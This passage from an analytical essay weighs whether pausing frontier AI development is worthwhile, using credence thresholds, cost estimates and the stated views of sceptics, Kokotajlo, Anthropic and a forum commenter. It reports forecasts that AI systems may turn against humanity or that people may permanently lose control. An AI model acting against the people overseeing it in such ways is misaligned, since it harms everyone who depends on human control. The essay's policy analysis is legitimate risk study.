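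At the other extreme, someone who is certain that a takeoff has begun and accepts the middle estimates of loss and effectiveness can oppose a pause only if it would cost more than 1.9 years of world output, twice the high estimate. Anyone who talks as if a takeoff is under way but rejects a pause must therefore expect a smaller loss, a less effective pause, or a far more expensive one.

In the column where risk falls only from 10% to 8%, the thresholds of 7% and 17.5% are close to the credences derived above. For people with those beliefs, a better estimate of whether a takeoff has begun could determine whether a pause is worthwhile.

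### What the two sides disagree about

Two people's credences in a takeoff explain their disagreement about pausing only if one credence is above the threshold and the other is below it. At a threshold of 3.7%, someone who puts the probability at 10% and someone who puts it at 60% should both pause. Most disputes about a pause must therefore have another source.

For many sceptics, the disagreement comes from the expected loss. In the adversarial collaboration described earlier, the sceptics put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%. If we use that as *q*, a takeoff has an expected loss of 2.4% of a year's output. This is less than the pause costs, so they should not pause even if they are certain that a takeoff has begun. If their figure for an unpaused takeoff were ten times as high, their threshold would still be 62%. Kokotajlo, by contrast, told Rodriguez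 and Cox that under current conditions AI systems are more likely than not to turn on us. Evidence that a takeoff had begun would not resolve this disagreement.

The surveys described earlier, by the research group AI Impacts and the Forecasting Research Institute, are also mainly useful for estimating the loss. Their questions are about catastrophe rather than whether a takeoff has begun, so their medians can't be compared directly with *C*/*L*.

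Amodei and the AI Futures Project both think AI progress has sped up. They differ mainly over what a pause would cost and achieve. Fortune reports that in June Anthropic supported a pause only if several well-funded companies near the frontier, in more than one country, stopped under the same conditions. By November the evidence about *p* had changed a great deal, but Anthropic's only policy change was the six-week training delay. This suggests that Amodei's other objections to a pause matter more to him than *p* does.

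People who agree that the danger is extreme also disagree about how well a pause would work. A commenter on *AI 2040: Plan A* puts the chance of extinction or lasting loss of control at 98% if the major companies continue much as they have. But he thinks restricting large data centers would achieve little, because researchers could publish an algorithm that makes AI superhuman on modest hardware. He would restrict the sharing of research instead. Someone objected in a reply that this would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. If a pause on large training runs lowered the commenter's 98% only to 96%, his threshold for that pause would be 17.5% on the middle estimates of cost and value, compared with 1% for someone who expects the pause to lower the risk from 75% to 40%.

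Kokotajlo also thinks that learning to align superintelligent systems will probably take more than a year, and he isn't sure that even a decade would be enough. A fall from 75% to 40% may therefore be too optimistic for a one-year pause, even in its supporters' view, unless the year is used to arrange a longer one. Plan A would delay superintelligence until 2040 through a verified agreement between the United States and China, and he still sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe under it. If the alternative is the group's 75%, the plan removes 60 percentage points of risk. With a 10% credence in a takeoff, and a catastrophe valued at 20 years of world output, that would be worth up to 1.2 years of output.

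The group gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20% chance of happening. That doesn't raise the threshold for the plan, because the estimate is of how likely governments are to choose the plan, not of what it would achieve. The estimate does matter to someone deciding whether to campaign for the plan or for something more modest.
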